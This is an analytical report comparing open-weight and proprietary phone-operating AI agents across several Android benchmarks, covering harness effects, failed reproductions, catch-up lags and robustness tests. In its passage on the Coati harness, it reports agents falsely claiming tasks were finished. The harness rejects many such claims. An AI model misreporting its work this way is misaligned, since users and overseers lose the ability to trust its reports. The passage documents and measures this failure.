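| BlueLM-GUI | September 2026 | Provisionally unreleased | 35B-A3B | 84.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | By September 2026 | Service tested | 125B-A6B | 84.5 |
| UI-Venus-2.0-27B | By September 2026 | Unreleased | 27B | 84.0 |
| PhoneBuddy | June 2026 | Open-weight | 4B | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | Open-weight | 27B | 81.9 |
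| Qwen3.7-Plus | By September 2026 | Service only | 397B-A17B | 81.0 |
| UI-Venus-2.0-9B | By September 2026 | Open-weight | 9B | 80.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | By September 2026 | Service only | Undisclosed | 80.1 |
| Holo3.1-35B-A3B | June 2026 | Open-weight | 35B-A3B | 79.3 |
| Holo4-35B-A3B | September 2026 | Open-weight | 35B-A3B | 77.6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | By September 2026 | Service only | Undisclosed | 72.4 |
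| Claude Opus 4.8 | By September 2026 | Service only | Undisclosed | 63.8 |

The top seven models are within four tasks of each other, which is about the standard error of a single score, so their order means little. vivo's researchers write that BlueLM-GUI is behind Qwen3.8-Flash, although BlueLM-GUI scores 0.4 points higher in their own table.

At least three of the seven are open-weight, and Qwen3.8-Flash may be a fourth. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reported that in late August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of a model with the same 125 billion parameters, six billion of them active. vivo used Alibaba's service, and it is unclear whether the service ran that model or a separate version. According to SemiAnalysis, a lookup table adds another 51 billion parameters to the download.

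General-purpose models have improved quickly even at a fixed size. In a comparison by vivo, Qwen's 27B model scored 64.2% in version 3.5, 70.3% in version 3.6 and 81.9% in version 3.8. Specialised training still adds a good deal to an older model. BlueLM-GUI, which vivo built from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 13.8 points more than that model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published AndroidWorld scores for their newest models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. Open-weight models have caught up with the proprietary models that have been tested, but those may not include the best ones. GPT-6 Astra would probably do well because it locates small targets on a screen very accurately, though a model can beat the current leaders by at most 17 tasks.

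### Who builds these systems

Chinese developers made 23 of the 25 models in vivo's comparison. Alibaba made 11 of them, including the Qwen models, MAI-UI and GUI-Owl. The other Chinese models come from Ant Group (UI-Venus), Tencent (PhoneBuddy), ByteDance (Seed and UI-TARS), Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM), StepFun (Step-GUI) and the phone makers vivo and Xiaomi. Google and Anthropic made the remaining two models. H Company, a French developer, isn't in the comparison, but it built its earlier Holo2 models by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

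Researchers at the phone maker vivo argue that an agent that automates phone tasks has direct commercial value because people reach most digital services through their phones. A phone maker can build an agent into the operating system, whereas an outside developer has to follow the rules for ordinary apps. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs as an app on the user's phone and operates other apps through Android's accessibility service. Google Play restricts autonomous use of this service, so the team distributes Coati as source code instead.

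The supply of open-weight models probably matters most for the Chinese laboratories. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai released large models within weeks of one another in the summer of 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes a change of strategy at Alibaba, which decided to publish weights from its top Max line for the first time after rivals had taken the open-weight lead. Each release gives other teams a better model to specialise, as Qwen3.5 did for Tencent, vivo and Ant Group. Several of these companies also run the apps and mini-apps that a phone agent would operate, so they have a stake in how people reach those services.

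The count of 23 out of 25 exaggerates the Chinese lead, because vivo chose which models to include and American labs seem less interested in publishing phone results. Most systems that scored above 90% in late 2025 ran at least partly on American models.

### What a larger harness adds

In October 2025, the company AskUI reported 94.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.8% in the comparison by vivo. A newer Anthropic model is unlikely to be that much worse at using phones, so most of the 31-point difference probably comes from the harness and the test conditions.

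Other systems from that autumn combined models from different companies. DroidRun used GPT-5 for reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro for acting, with both screenshots and the accessibility tree as input. It reached 91.4%, as did mobile-use, which combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and the open-weight Llama 4 Scout. AskUI's agent, DroidRun and mobile-use are all open according to their makers, but this refers to the harness, and users still have to pay for access to the proprietary models.

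Ying and colleagues tested how much the harness matters by running four harnesses with the same model (Gemini 3.8 Flash), emulator, tasks and step limits.

| Harness | Trials | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 1 | 59.1 |
| FinalRun | 1 | 59.9 |
| Artemis, accessibility service only | 3 | 77.6 |
| Coati | 3 | 86.5 |

The best and worst results differ by 27 points, more than the range of the single-model table. Much of Coati's lead came from 42 tasks in apps where the agent has to enter or edit many values, such as recipe and expense apps. Coati completed an average of 33.7 of these tasks, while Midscene.js completed 16.

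Simple fixes to a harness can raise an agent's score without any change to the model. An earlier version of Coati completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the team found that most of its 32 failures weren't reasoning errors. In 14 cases, the harness stopped the agent while it still had steps left. In ten, the agent ran out of steps after mistaking a loading app for a blank screen. Two more failed because a slider stopped just short of its maximum. Fixes such as waiting for an app to appear recovered nine tasks.

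Coati also checks the agent's work. After each action, a second, cheaper model compares the screens before and after with the expected result. When the agent reports that the task is finished, the harness compares the last screen from each app with the values in the user's request. It rejected 61 such reports over three trials. The checks didn't clearly raise the success rate, which was 89.7% in the single trial without them. Of the completions the harness accepted, 8.0% were false without the checks and 5.4% with them. These two figures are based on only 25 false completions in total, so the improvement may be partly luck.

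The developers of the rival harnesses report scores of around 90% in their own tests. Ying and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to step limits. AndroidWorld allows about ten steps for a simple task, while the released versions of the rivals are built for up to about 120. Some also change an app's data by command instead of through the screen. The stricter limits make the comparison more uniform, but they suit Coati, whose developers had already corrected its failures on this benchmark. Its lead would probably be smaller on tasks that none of the teams had seen.

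Another team also found that the harness had a large effect. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the older Gemini 3 Flash alone and inside two harnesses. On 104 of AndroidWorld's tasks, the model completed 48 alone, 71 in FinalRun, which supplies written knowledge about the apps, and 83 in MobileRun.

The two kinds of score can't share one ranking. Coati, which uses Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 86.5%, compared with 85.1% for Holo4-27B. But with a simple prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 62.1% of the tasks in tests by Lim and colleagues, so Coati's higher score doesn't show that Gemini 3.8 Flash is the better model. Someone choosing a finished agent should look at the whole system's score, cost and step limit, while someone choosing a model to build on needs a comparison in which every model has the same help.

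A fair comparison also requires that each agent get the same number of attempts. H Company's Surfer 2, which paired OpenAI's o3 with an earlier Holo model, completed 87.1% of the tasks on the first attempt and 93.1% within three.

### What happens when another team repeats the test

Even a single model needs a basic harness, and developers use one that suits their model. H Company, for instance, tested Holo4 in its own harness and averaged its scores over two to four runs. Lim and colleagues tested many models on AndroidWorld in the same set-up, and some scored much lower than their published results.

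| Model | Published score (%) | Score in the common set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, Thinking version | 71.6 | 70.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4 | 61.0 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.9 | 53.4 |

Chance can't explain the larger drops. MAI-UI-8B completed 60 tasks in each of four runs, but its published score implies 82. Something systematic must differ, perhaps the prompt, the image size or the step limit.

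The lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Qwen3.6-27B completed only 27.6% of the tasks in this set-up, but Yan and colleagues measured 67.1% and vivo's comparison gives 70.3%. Those two results are close, so the common set-up most likely doesn't suit the model. The same setting can also help one model and hurt another. Qwen3.8-27B completed 62 tasks with reasoning on and 46 with it off, whereas the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B completed 34 and the ordinary version 59.

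A published score is therefore best read as what a model can do in a harness that suits it. A developer who puts the same model into an existing product may see much worse performance, at least until they adapt the prompt and settings. This applies to both open-weight and proprietary models.

### How long did open-weight models take to catch up?

Release dates give a rough measure of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. The table pairs three proprietary scores with open-weight models that later matched them or fell short by less than one task.

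| Proprietary model | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, 69.7%, October 2025 | Holo2-30B-A3B, 71.6%, November 2025 | About 1 month |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, 69.7%, October 2025 | MAI-UI-8B, 70.7%, January 2026 | About 3 months |
| AutoGLM-Mobile, 80.2%, September 2025 | PhoneBuddy, 83.2%, June 2026 | About 9 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max, 85.3%, August 2026 | Holo4-27B, 85.1%, September 2026 | About 2 months |

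The length of the lag depends on which models are counted. Holo2-30B-A3B's licence forbids commercial use, so a company that wanted to replace Google's model would have had to wait for MAI-UI-8B. The lag might be about three months rather than nine, because Zhipu released a version of AutoGLM before the end of 2025. It is unclear whether that version performs as well as the one that scored 80.2%.

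Chance alone can produce a lag of a few months. The best open-weight score in these tables rose from 46.6% in January 2025 to 85.1% in September 2026, or about 1.9 points a month. A single AndroidWorld score of around 70% has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 6 points. That equals about three months of progress. If both teams had run their tests again, MAI-UI-8B's three-month lag behind Gemini could therefore have been zero or six months.

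The test conditions also differed. Google tested Gemini 2.5 Computer Use from screenshots alone, with the benchmark's default step limits, while H Company ran Holo2 inside Surfer 2. Google built its model for general computer use, whereas Alibaba trained MAI-UI with phone tasks as a main target. A specialised model can match a general one on phone tasks while still trailing it on other tasks.

The lag measures how soon someone could download a model with a similar published score on these 116 tasks. This is useful to a developer with simple tasks in mind. It is a much weaker measure of the overall gap between open-weight and proprietary models, because proprietary models are already close to the top score on AndroidWorld. Open-weight models can therefore catch up on this benchmark even if a wide gap remains on harder tasks.

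## How large is the gap on harder tests and on real phones?

On phone tests harder than AndroidWorld, the best proprietary models on sale led the best downloadable ones by 18 to 29 percentage points in comparisons from May to September 2026. Kimi K3, whose weights came out at the end of July, has since matched the best proprietary models on one of these tests, MobileWorld, which runs on an emulator. The gap is wide in the comparisons on physical phones, which don't include Kimi K3. Two small agents, Qwen-UI-Agent and BlueLM-GUI, score higher than the proprietary services, but neither has a confirmed public release.

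### The best scores on each test

The May results in the table come from Sui and colleagues, the July results from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* and the September results from the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report*. The table leaves out unreleased agents and models whose status is uncertain. The last column is the open-weight model's failure rate divided by the proprietary model's.

| Test | Date | Best proprietary (%) | Best open-weight (%) | Gap (points) | Failure ratio |
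|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidDaily | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, 62.0 | GLM-4.6V, 33.1 | 28.9 | 1.8 |
| MobileWorld, screen only | July 2026 | Seed 2.1 Pro, 73.2 | Kimi K2.6, 55.6 | 17.6 | 1.7 |
| MobileWorld-Real | July 2026 | Seed 2.1 Pro, 88.7 | Kimi K2.6, 62.6 | 26.1 | 3.3 |
| AndroidDaily, as run by Alibaba | July 2026 | Seed 2.1 Pro, 95.2 | GELab-Zero-4B, 73.4 | 21.8 | 5.5 |
| MobileGUI-VBench | September 2026 | Seed 2.1 Pro, 82.3 | Qwen3.6-27B, 64.4 | 17.9 | 2.0 |

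When the best scores are high, the gap in points understates how much more often the weaker model fails. On MobileWorld-Real, Seed 2.1 Pro failed about one task in nine, while Kimi K2.6 failed more than one in three. Gaps of this size are too large to be due to chance. Even on MobileWorld, a short test with the smallest gap, the gap is nearly three times the standard error of about six points.

When Kong and colleagues introduced MobileWorld in December 2025, the best harness completed 51.7% of all 201 tasks and the best single model completed 20.9%. Most single models completed under 10% of the tasks that required asking the user a question, and almost none of those that required outside tools. The July scores leave out both kinds of task, so they don't show whether the gap is wider on them.

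On AndroidDaily, GLM-4.6V, a general-purpose model from Zhipu, trailed Gemini 3 Flash by 26.8 points on tasks within one app and by 36.5 points on tasks that needed two or more. The open-weight models trained specifically to operate interfaces did even worse on the multi-app tasks. The best of them, Step-GUI-30A3, completed 17.6%, and MAI-UI-8B completed 1.4%.

Errors by GRADE, AndroidDaily's judge model, may make the May gap look smaller than it is, because they tend to raise low scores and lower high ones. If GRADE's measured error rates applied to every agent, the real gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.6V would be about 38 points instead of 29. They probably don't, because MAI-UI-8B scored 9.7% overall, and at those rates even an agent that failed every task would average 12.9%. GRADE therefore seems to pass fewer of the weakest agents' failures than those rates imply, and the true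 gap is more likely between 28 and 38 points.

The two real-phone tests from Alibaba and vivo have five models in common.

| Model | Access | MobileWorld-Real (%) | MobileGUI-VBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.1 Pro | Service only | 88.7 | 82.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Service only | 84.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Service only | 72.7 | 49.6 |
| PhoneBuddy, 4B | Open-weight | 53.5 | 39.0 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | Open-weight | 33.0 | 24.1 |

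Both tests rank these models in the same order, which is some evidence that the results reflect more than each test maker's preferences. But the gaps between the models differ greatly between the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 is within four points of the leader on Alibaba's test but 25 points behind on vivo's, where the agent often has to consult the user. Three open-weight Qwen models score higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on vivo's test. On MobileWorld-Real, by contrast, it has the lowest score of the four leading services but is still 22 points above Kimi K2.6. Replacing a proprietary model with an open-weight one might therefore reduce performance a lot or not at all, depending on which proprietary model is replaced and how often the agent has to consult the user.

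Kimi K2.6 also has a trillion parameters, more than most developers can run. PhoneBuddy has only four billion parameters and comes within ten points of Kimi K2.6 on MobileWorld-Real, but it trails Seed 2.1 Pro by 35 points on the same test.

### How much depends on a model's status

Some of these gaps change considerably if one model is reclassified as open-weight or proprietary. Alibaba's tables label Qwen 3.7 Plus inconsistently, but it is available only as a service. vivo counts GLM5.3-Flash as open-source, but it is unconfirmed whether its weights have been released.

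In their October paper on mock apps, Wang and colleagues mistakenly list Kimi K3 as proprietary, with a score of 74.4% on MobileWorld's screen-only tasks. Moonshot AI had released the model's weights more than two months earlier, as reported in The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

The next table shows the gap under each classification. A positive number means the best proprietary model is ahead, and a negative number means the best open-weight model is ahead. Only the Kimi K3 row includes Kimi K3.

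| Test | Model | Gap if proprietary | Gap if open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld, screen only | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 17.6 | 10.9 |
| MobileWorld-Real | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.1 | 16.0 |
| MobileGUI-VBench | GLM5.3-Flash | 17.9 | 15.9 |
| MobileWorld, screen only | Kimi K3 | 18.8 | −1.2 |
| MobileWorld, screen only | Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | 26.5 | −8.9 |
| MobileWorld-Real | Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | 29.6 | −3.5 |
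| MobileGUI-VBench | BlueLM-GUI | 23.0 | −5.1 |

Kimi K3 belongs in the right-hand column because anyone can download it. Its 1.2-point lead over Seed 2.1 Pro equals little more than one of the 117 tasks, so the two are level. That is a large change from July, when the best downloadable model in Alibaba's comparison was 17.6 points behind. Alibaba published that comparison within days of Kimi K3's release but tested the older Kimi K2.6, so the reported gap was out of date almost immediately.

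Qwen 3.7 Plus belongs in the left-hand column, so the wide July gaps stand for the models tested at the time. GLM5.3-Flash changes little either way. Alibaba's MobileWorld table gives a size for the 235B version of MAI-UI, as it does for downloadable models, but according to the project page, *MAI-UI*, only the 2B and 8B versions are open. This doesn't affect the gap, because the 235B version scored 39.7% on MobileWorld, below both Kimi K2.6 and the downloadable GUI-Owl-1.5-32B.

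### The two small agents with the highest scores

Qwen-UI-Agent's 27B version came first on every phone test in Alibaba's report, with 82.1% on MobileWorld's screen-only tasks, 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real and 97.5% on AndroidDaily. BlueLM-GUI came first on MobileGUI-VBench with 87.4%. If both were open-weight, open-weight models would lead on all of these tests, where proprietary models usually lead.

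Neither Qwen-UI-Agent nor BlueLM-GUI can be counted as open-weight on present evidence. On 24 August 2026, eesel AI found no weights or paid service for Qwen-UI-Agent. Alibaba may still release the weights, as it did for two of the MAI-UI models. No release of BlueLM-GUI's weights has been confirmed.

Each agent also leads mainly on tests that its own developers built. AndroidDaily is a partial exception, since it comes from outside Alibaba, but Alibaba ran the July test itself.

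The agents' leads over the best proprietary service are small for tests of this size.

| Test | Agent | Lead over Seed 2.1 Pro (points) | Standard error of the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld, screen only | Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| MobileWorld-Real | Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| AndroidDaily, if 235 tasks | Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| MobileGUI-VBench | BlueLM-GUI | 5.1 | 4.1 |

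Each lead is less than twice its standard error. Qwen-UI-Agent is ahead on all three of its tests, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but a harness or judge that suited the agent would also produce this result. The scores are better evidence that a small model can match the proprietary services on these tests than that it can beat them.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the open-weight model from which vivo built BlueLM-GUI, scored 42.2% on MobileGUI-VBench. Further training by vivo added 45 points, putting BlueLM-GUI ahead of Seed 2.1 Pro. If the result holds up outside vivo, an open-weight model of modest size can reach the top of this test, given the phones, accounts and judges needed to train it.

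A small model doesn't do equally well on every benchmark, though. The 35B-A3B version of Qwen-UI-Agent scored 87.4% on MobileWorld-Real, only five points below the 27B version, but 65.0% on MobileWorld, 17 points below. Doubling the step limit to 100 raised the MobileWorld score to just 68.4%. Alibaba says the 65.0% score beats every general-purpose model except Seed 2.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, but its table also shows GPT-5.6 Sol ahead, at 70.1%.

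Running each agent on the other company's test would be the most useful check. vivo's comparison doesn't include Qwen-UI-Agent, and Alibaba's report came out about two months before BlueLM-GUI's.

### Why AndroidDaily scores rose from 62% to above 92%

In May 2026, Sui and colleagues reported that the strongest model completed 62.0% of AndroidDaily tasks. In July, Alibaba reported scores above 92% for four proprietary services. No model appears in both sets of results, but four models in the first set are closely related to models in the second.

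| Tested in May | Score (%) | Tested in July | Score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.8 | 35.2 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | Seed 2.1 Pro | 95.2 | 49.8 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 22.9 | UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B | 61.7 | 38.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, Think | 21.6 | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, Instruct | 60.9 | 39.3 |

Most of the rise must come from the test, because better models can't explain differences this large. Seed 2.1 Pro beats Seed 2.0 Pro by 10 points on MobileWorld and 1.5 points on MobileGUI-VBench, far less than 50. The two GUI-Owl models are different variants, and the Think version may well be worse at phone tasks. But the UI-Venus and Gemini pairs differ by about as much, so the variant is unlikely to be the main reason.

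#### Two versions of the task set

The most likely cause is that the two teams used different tasks. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier version of AndroidDaily with 235 tasks in transport, shopping, social media, entertainment and local services. Kong and colleagues count 48 apps in that version. The May 2026 version has 350 tasks in 94 apps and also covers content creation. The video editor CapCut has the most tasks, 31, and the photo editor Meitu has 30. Nearly two thirds of the 350 tasks have three or more requirements.

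Alibaba's report cites the paper on the 350-task version of AndroidDaily. But Wang and colleagues, several of whom are also on the Qwen-UI-Agent team, reprint the July totals as AndroidDaily-235 scores. This suggests that the July scores come from the older set, which is probably easier.

One model has a score on both versions. Step-GUI-8B completed 52.5% of the older set, according to Wang and colleagues, and 29.1% of the newer one. Harder additions can't account for the whole drop. Suppose that the new version kept all 235 old tasks and added 115, and that Step-GUI-8B failed every one of the additions. Its score would then have been

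0.525 × 235 ÷ 350 ≈ 0.35

or 35%. The actual score was six points lower, even though this calculation assumes the worst about the new tasks. Luck may account for some of the difference. Otherwise, the developers of the benchmark must have replaced or changed some of the old tasks, or marked them more strictly.

#### Judges, exclusions and time limits

The judge probably differed as well. At GRADE's measured error rate, an agent that completed every task would score only about 88%, yet six models in Alibaba's table scored above 92%, including the smaller Qwen-UI-Agent at 93.9%. Either Alibaba used a more lenient judge, or GRADE makes far fewer mistakes on easier tasks. eesel AI reports that, according to the project's website, some judge, harness and task-subset settings differ from the official evaluations.

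Alibaba may also have excluded attempts spoiled by a broken page or an expired login, as it does on MobileWorld-Real. That could explain why scores such as 95.2% and 93.0% don't match a whole number of tasks out of either 235 or 350, but so could averaging over several runs.

Time limits seem less important. Sui and colleagues report that their 40-minute limit often cut off Gemini 3 Pro, which needed 30 seconds per step. But the Seed pair shows the largest difference, and Seed 2.0 Pro needed less than ten seconds per step, so even the maximum of 60 steps took under ten minutes. Alibaba followed each benchmark's official step limit unless it stated otherwise.

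#### What can be compared

The July test was easier than the May test, so the scores can't show whether any model improved between the two dates. GUI-Owl's scores of a fifth in May and three fifths in July don't mean that it tripled the share of everyday phone tasks it could complete. The gap between open-weight and proprietary models fell from 28.9 to 21.8 points, but this doesn't show that open-weight models were catching up, because the best models had almost no room left to score higher on the easier test.

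Comparisons within each set of results are much safer. In both sets, the leading proprietary services are ahead of every downloadable model by more than 20 points. The July gap, however, depends on an unusual result from GELab-Zero-4B, the best downloadable model in that comparison. It scored 73.4% on AndroidDaily, which its developer, StepFun, helped to build, but only 31.3% on MobileWorld-Real. Without it, the best downloadable model would be PhoneBuddy at 69.0%, and the gap would be 26.2 points, almost the same as on MobileWorld-Real.

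### How many months behind?

The gap can also be measured as the time open-weight models take to catch up. On MobileWorld's screen-only tasks, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 63.2%. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored lower. The first downloadable model in these comparisons to beat Seed 2.0 Pro was Kimi K3, released more than five months after it. Kimi K3 also matched Seed 2.1 Pro, which came out in June. A single strong release can therefore change the estimate by several months, since the lag is more than five months measured from Seed 2.0 Pro but one or two months measured from Seed 2.1 Pro.

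On real phones, the lag is longer for the models tested so far. Seven months after Seed 2.0 Pro's release, the best downloadable model in vivo's comparison was still 16 points behind its score of 80.8% on MobileGUI-VBench. On MobileWorld-Real, Kimi K2.6 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by nearly 24 points in July, five months after Gemini 3.1 Pro's release. Kimi K3 might have closed either gap, but neither comparison included it.

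At the end of July, open-weight models appeared to be only a short time behind proprietary ones in general ability. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of different skills. That was the fourth-best result in the world. Moonshot AI acknowledges on its launch page, *Kimi K3*, that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A rank can't be converted precisely into months, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 that same month, so a downloadable model in fourth place can't have been far behind. The MobileWorld result also suggests a short lag. The real-phone results suggest a longer one, but Kimi K3 has not yet been tested on real phones.

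These estimates are for summer 2026. None of the phone comparisons includes Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, so the proprietary lead may have grown again since then.

They also depend on Kimi K3, which is too large for most teams to run. The gap is much wider for teams that need a model they can run on their own hardware. In Alibaba's MobileWorld comparison, the best downloadable model small enough for that, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 43.9% of the tasks. That was 29 points behind Seed 2.1 Pro and 19 points behind what Seed 2.0 Pro achieved in February.

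## Why do models that match on AndroidWorld separate on real phones?

Models that match on AndroidWorld seem to separate on real phones for several reasons. Many open-weight agents were trained in the apps AndroidWorld uses, which raises their scores there more than elsewhere. Few of them seem to have learned when to ask the user, which some real-phone tests require. A model's total size explains little of the difference. Pop-ups and lost taps hurt agents of every kind, but in the one comparison that includes proprietary models, they lower those models' scores as much as the open-weight models' scores.

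The separation also appears on emulators, which both AndroidWorld and MobileWorld use. Cheng and colleagues list AndroidWorld scores next to scores on MobileWorld's screen-only tasks. The middle column of the table roughly estimates how each model would do on MobileWorld if only task length changed. Tasks average 14.3 steps in AndroidWorld and 27.8 in MobileWorld. If every step is equally reliable, a success rate of *s* on AndroidWorld becomes *s*^(27.8/14.3), or about *s*^1.94, on MobileWorld.

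| Model | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileWorld, estimated from length (%) | MobileWorld, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.3 | 37 | 51.3 |
| Step-GUI-4B | 63.9 | 42 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on OpenMobile | 64.7 | 43 | 17.7 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7 | 51 | 27.5 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.6 | 52 | 33.3 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 73.7 | 55 | 17.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest AndroidWorld score in the table but the highest MobileWorld score. Longer tasks alone can't explain this, because they would leave the models in the same order. Features specific to physical phones can't explain it either.

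Part of the mismatch may come from the AndroidWorld scores. Lim and colleagues measured 51.7% for MAI-UI-8B in their common set-up, against the published 70.7%. Applying the same formula to 51.7% gives 28%, almost exactly what the model scored on MobileWorld. Much of this model's apparent drop could therefore be due to a harness that suited it on AndroidWorld.

### Training in the benchmark's own apps

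Developers often train agents in the apps that AndroidWorld uses. *MobileRL* (2025) describes training agents with reinforcement learning on 2,000 training tasks from AndroidWorld and 1,103 from AndroidLab, another emulator benchmark, then testing them on the same two benchmarks. *MobileForge* (2026) presents a way to adapt agents without human labels and lists as a limitation that its training covers only AndroidWorld apps.

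This kind of practice helps most on the apps where it took place. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on recordings from AndroidWorld's apps, its score rose by 17 points on AndroidWorld but by only 8 each on AndroidLab and MobileWorld. The model also learned something general, since its MobileWorld score nearly doubled from a low base. Their check for copied test tasks, described earlier, found little copying, and the model did better on AndroidWorld tasks when its training data covered more of the functions they needed, such as setting a date or adding a title. So the advantage seems to come from knowing the apps rather than having seen the answers.

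*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much an agent's performance depends on the app. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, keeps the request fixed and changes only the app, such as setting a 6 p.m. alarm in several clock apps. It has 100 tasks in ten categories and 52 apps, 11 from AndroidWorld and 41 new. For each task-app pair, the team wrote a program to check the result and confirmed that a person could do the task with the six basic actions available to the agents. About half of the tasks come from AndroidWorld and the rest are new, which separates the effect of familiar tasks from the effect of familiar apps.

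| Model | AndroidWorld task, original app (%) | AndroidWorld task, new app (%) | New task, original app (%) | New task, new app (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1 | 52.1 | 79.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 47.8 |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9 | 28.6 | 23.2 | 19.1 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.4 | 25.3 | 40.0 | 27.4 |
| Average of 13 agents | 46.0 | 32.7 | 45.2 | 31.4 |

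The average agent scored about 13 points lower when the app changed, whether or not the task came from AndroidWorld, but changing the task had almost no effect. UI Voyager-4B, a small GUI-specialised model, is the exception. In AndroidWorld's own apps, it completed 53.9% of the AndroidWorld tasks but only 23.2% of the new ones, although the two sets were equally hard for the average agent. It seems to have been fitted to the benchmark's tasks as well as its apps.

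Proprietary models also score lower when the AndroidWorld tasks move to unfamiliar apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped 29 points, the largest fall of any agent, and kept 64% of its original score, while the open-weight MAI-UI-8B kept 68%. Unfamiliar apps therefore lowered every agent's score without widening the proprietary lead. Some of the new apps may also be harder to use. Tran and colleagues point out that outsiders generally don't know which apps these models trained on, so Gemini may have been trained on AndroidWorld's apps as well.

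Agents in a new app seem to know roughly what to do but not where to find the controls they need. In one test, five locally run agents tried tasks with and without a short list of sub-goals, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from the request without seeing the app. The list raised success from 37.8% to 40.9% in five of the ten categories and lowered it from 18.3% to 14.8% in the other five.

Most apps that people use every day aren't in AndroidWorld, so a model that learned mainly from AndroidWorld's apps starts at a disadvantage on a real phone. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) cites a version of AndroidWorld that separates new details, new tasks and new apps, and reports that an agent did better in the target app after training in it.

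### Do proprietary models recover better from surprises?

Sui and colleagues explain the AndroidDaily results differently. They read the logs of the attempts and concluded that the leading general-purpose models were much better at getting back on course, which they say accounts for much of the performance gap. When a page loaded slowly or a pop-up led to the wrong screen, these models tended to go back or make a new plan. GUI-specialised models more often continued along the wrong path or kept returning to the same few screens until they ran out of steps.

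Sui and colleagues also describe an agent that had to choose pizza from a food menu that didn't include any. It tapped scrambled eggs with tomato, which looked similar. When the researchers showed the same model the same image and only asked about it, the model correctly answered that there was no pizza. The agent's input had also contained the list of allowed actions, the history and the required output format, and the researchers suspect that this extra material interferes with the model's visual reasoning. If so, a model's score on questions about images may overestimate how well it sees while operating a phone.

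These observations are plausible, but they come from reading logs of different models failing at different points. Two papers from August 2026 run controlled tests that give every model the same unexpected event and compare how much its performance drops. Only one of them includes proprietary models.

#### AndroidReality: disturbing a familiar benchmark

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, added 24 kinds of disturbance to AndroidWorld. Software between the agent and the emulator intervenes at three points in the loop:

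*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *T̃*(*s*ₜ, φ_A(*a*ₜ))

*õ*ₜ₊₁ = φ_S(*s*ₜ₊₁)

The agent chooses an action *a*ₜ, which φ_A may delay or drop. The altered transition function *T̃* may then lead to an unexpected screen, and φ_S may change how that screen looks before the agent sees it. The request and the check for success stay the same.

| What changes | Examples | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| State | Text size, dark theme, display density, landscape view, half-loaded pages | Largest and most consistent losses |
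| Transition | Advertisements, permission requests, security warnings, notifications, update prompts | From about 2 to 30 points, depending on the agent |
| Action | Delayed or lost taps, frozen screens, an app that needs restarting, a jump to the home screen | Smallest losses for most agents |

Taps that don't register do relatively little damage because agents usually try again when nothing happens. A changed layout is worse, since an agent may keep tapping where a button would normally be.

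Liu and colleagues tested eight open-weight GUI-specialised models with 2B to 32B parameters on 116 tasks. Each task had one disturbance, the same for every model, and agents could take up to 20 times as many steps as a person needed. They report that scores dropped by 13 to 36 points. Larger models didn't lose less. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B fell from 67.7% to 43.1%, and the 4B version fell from 43.1% to 29.7%.

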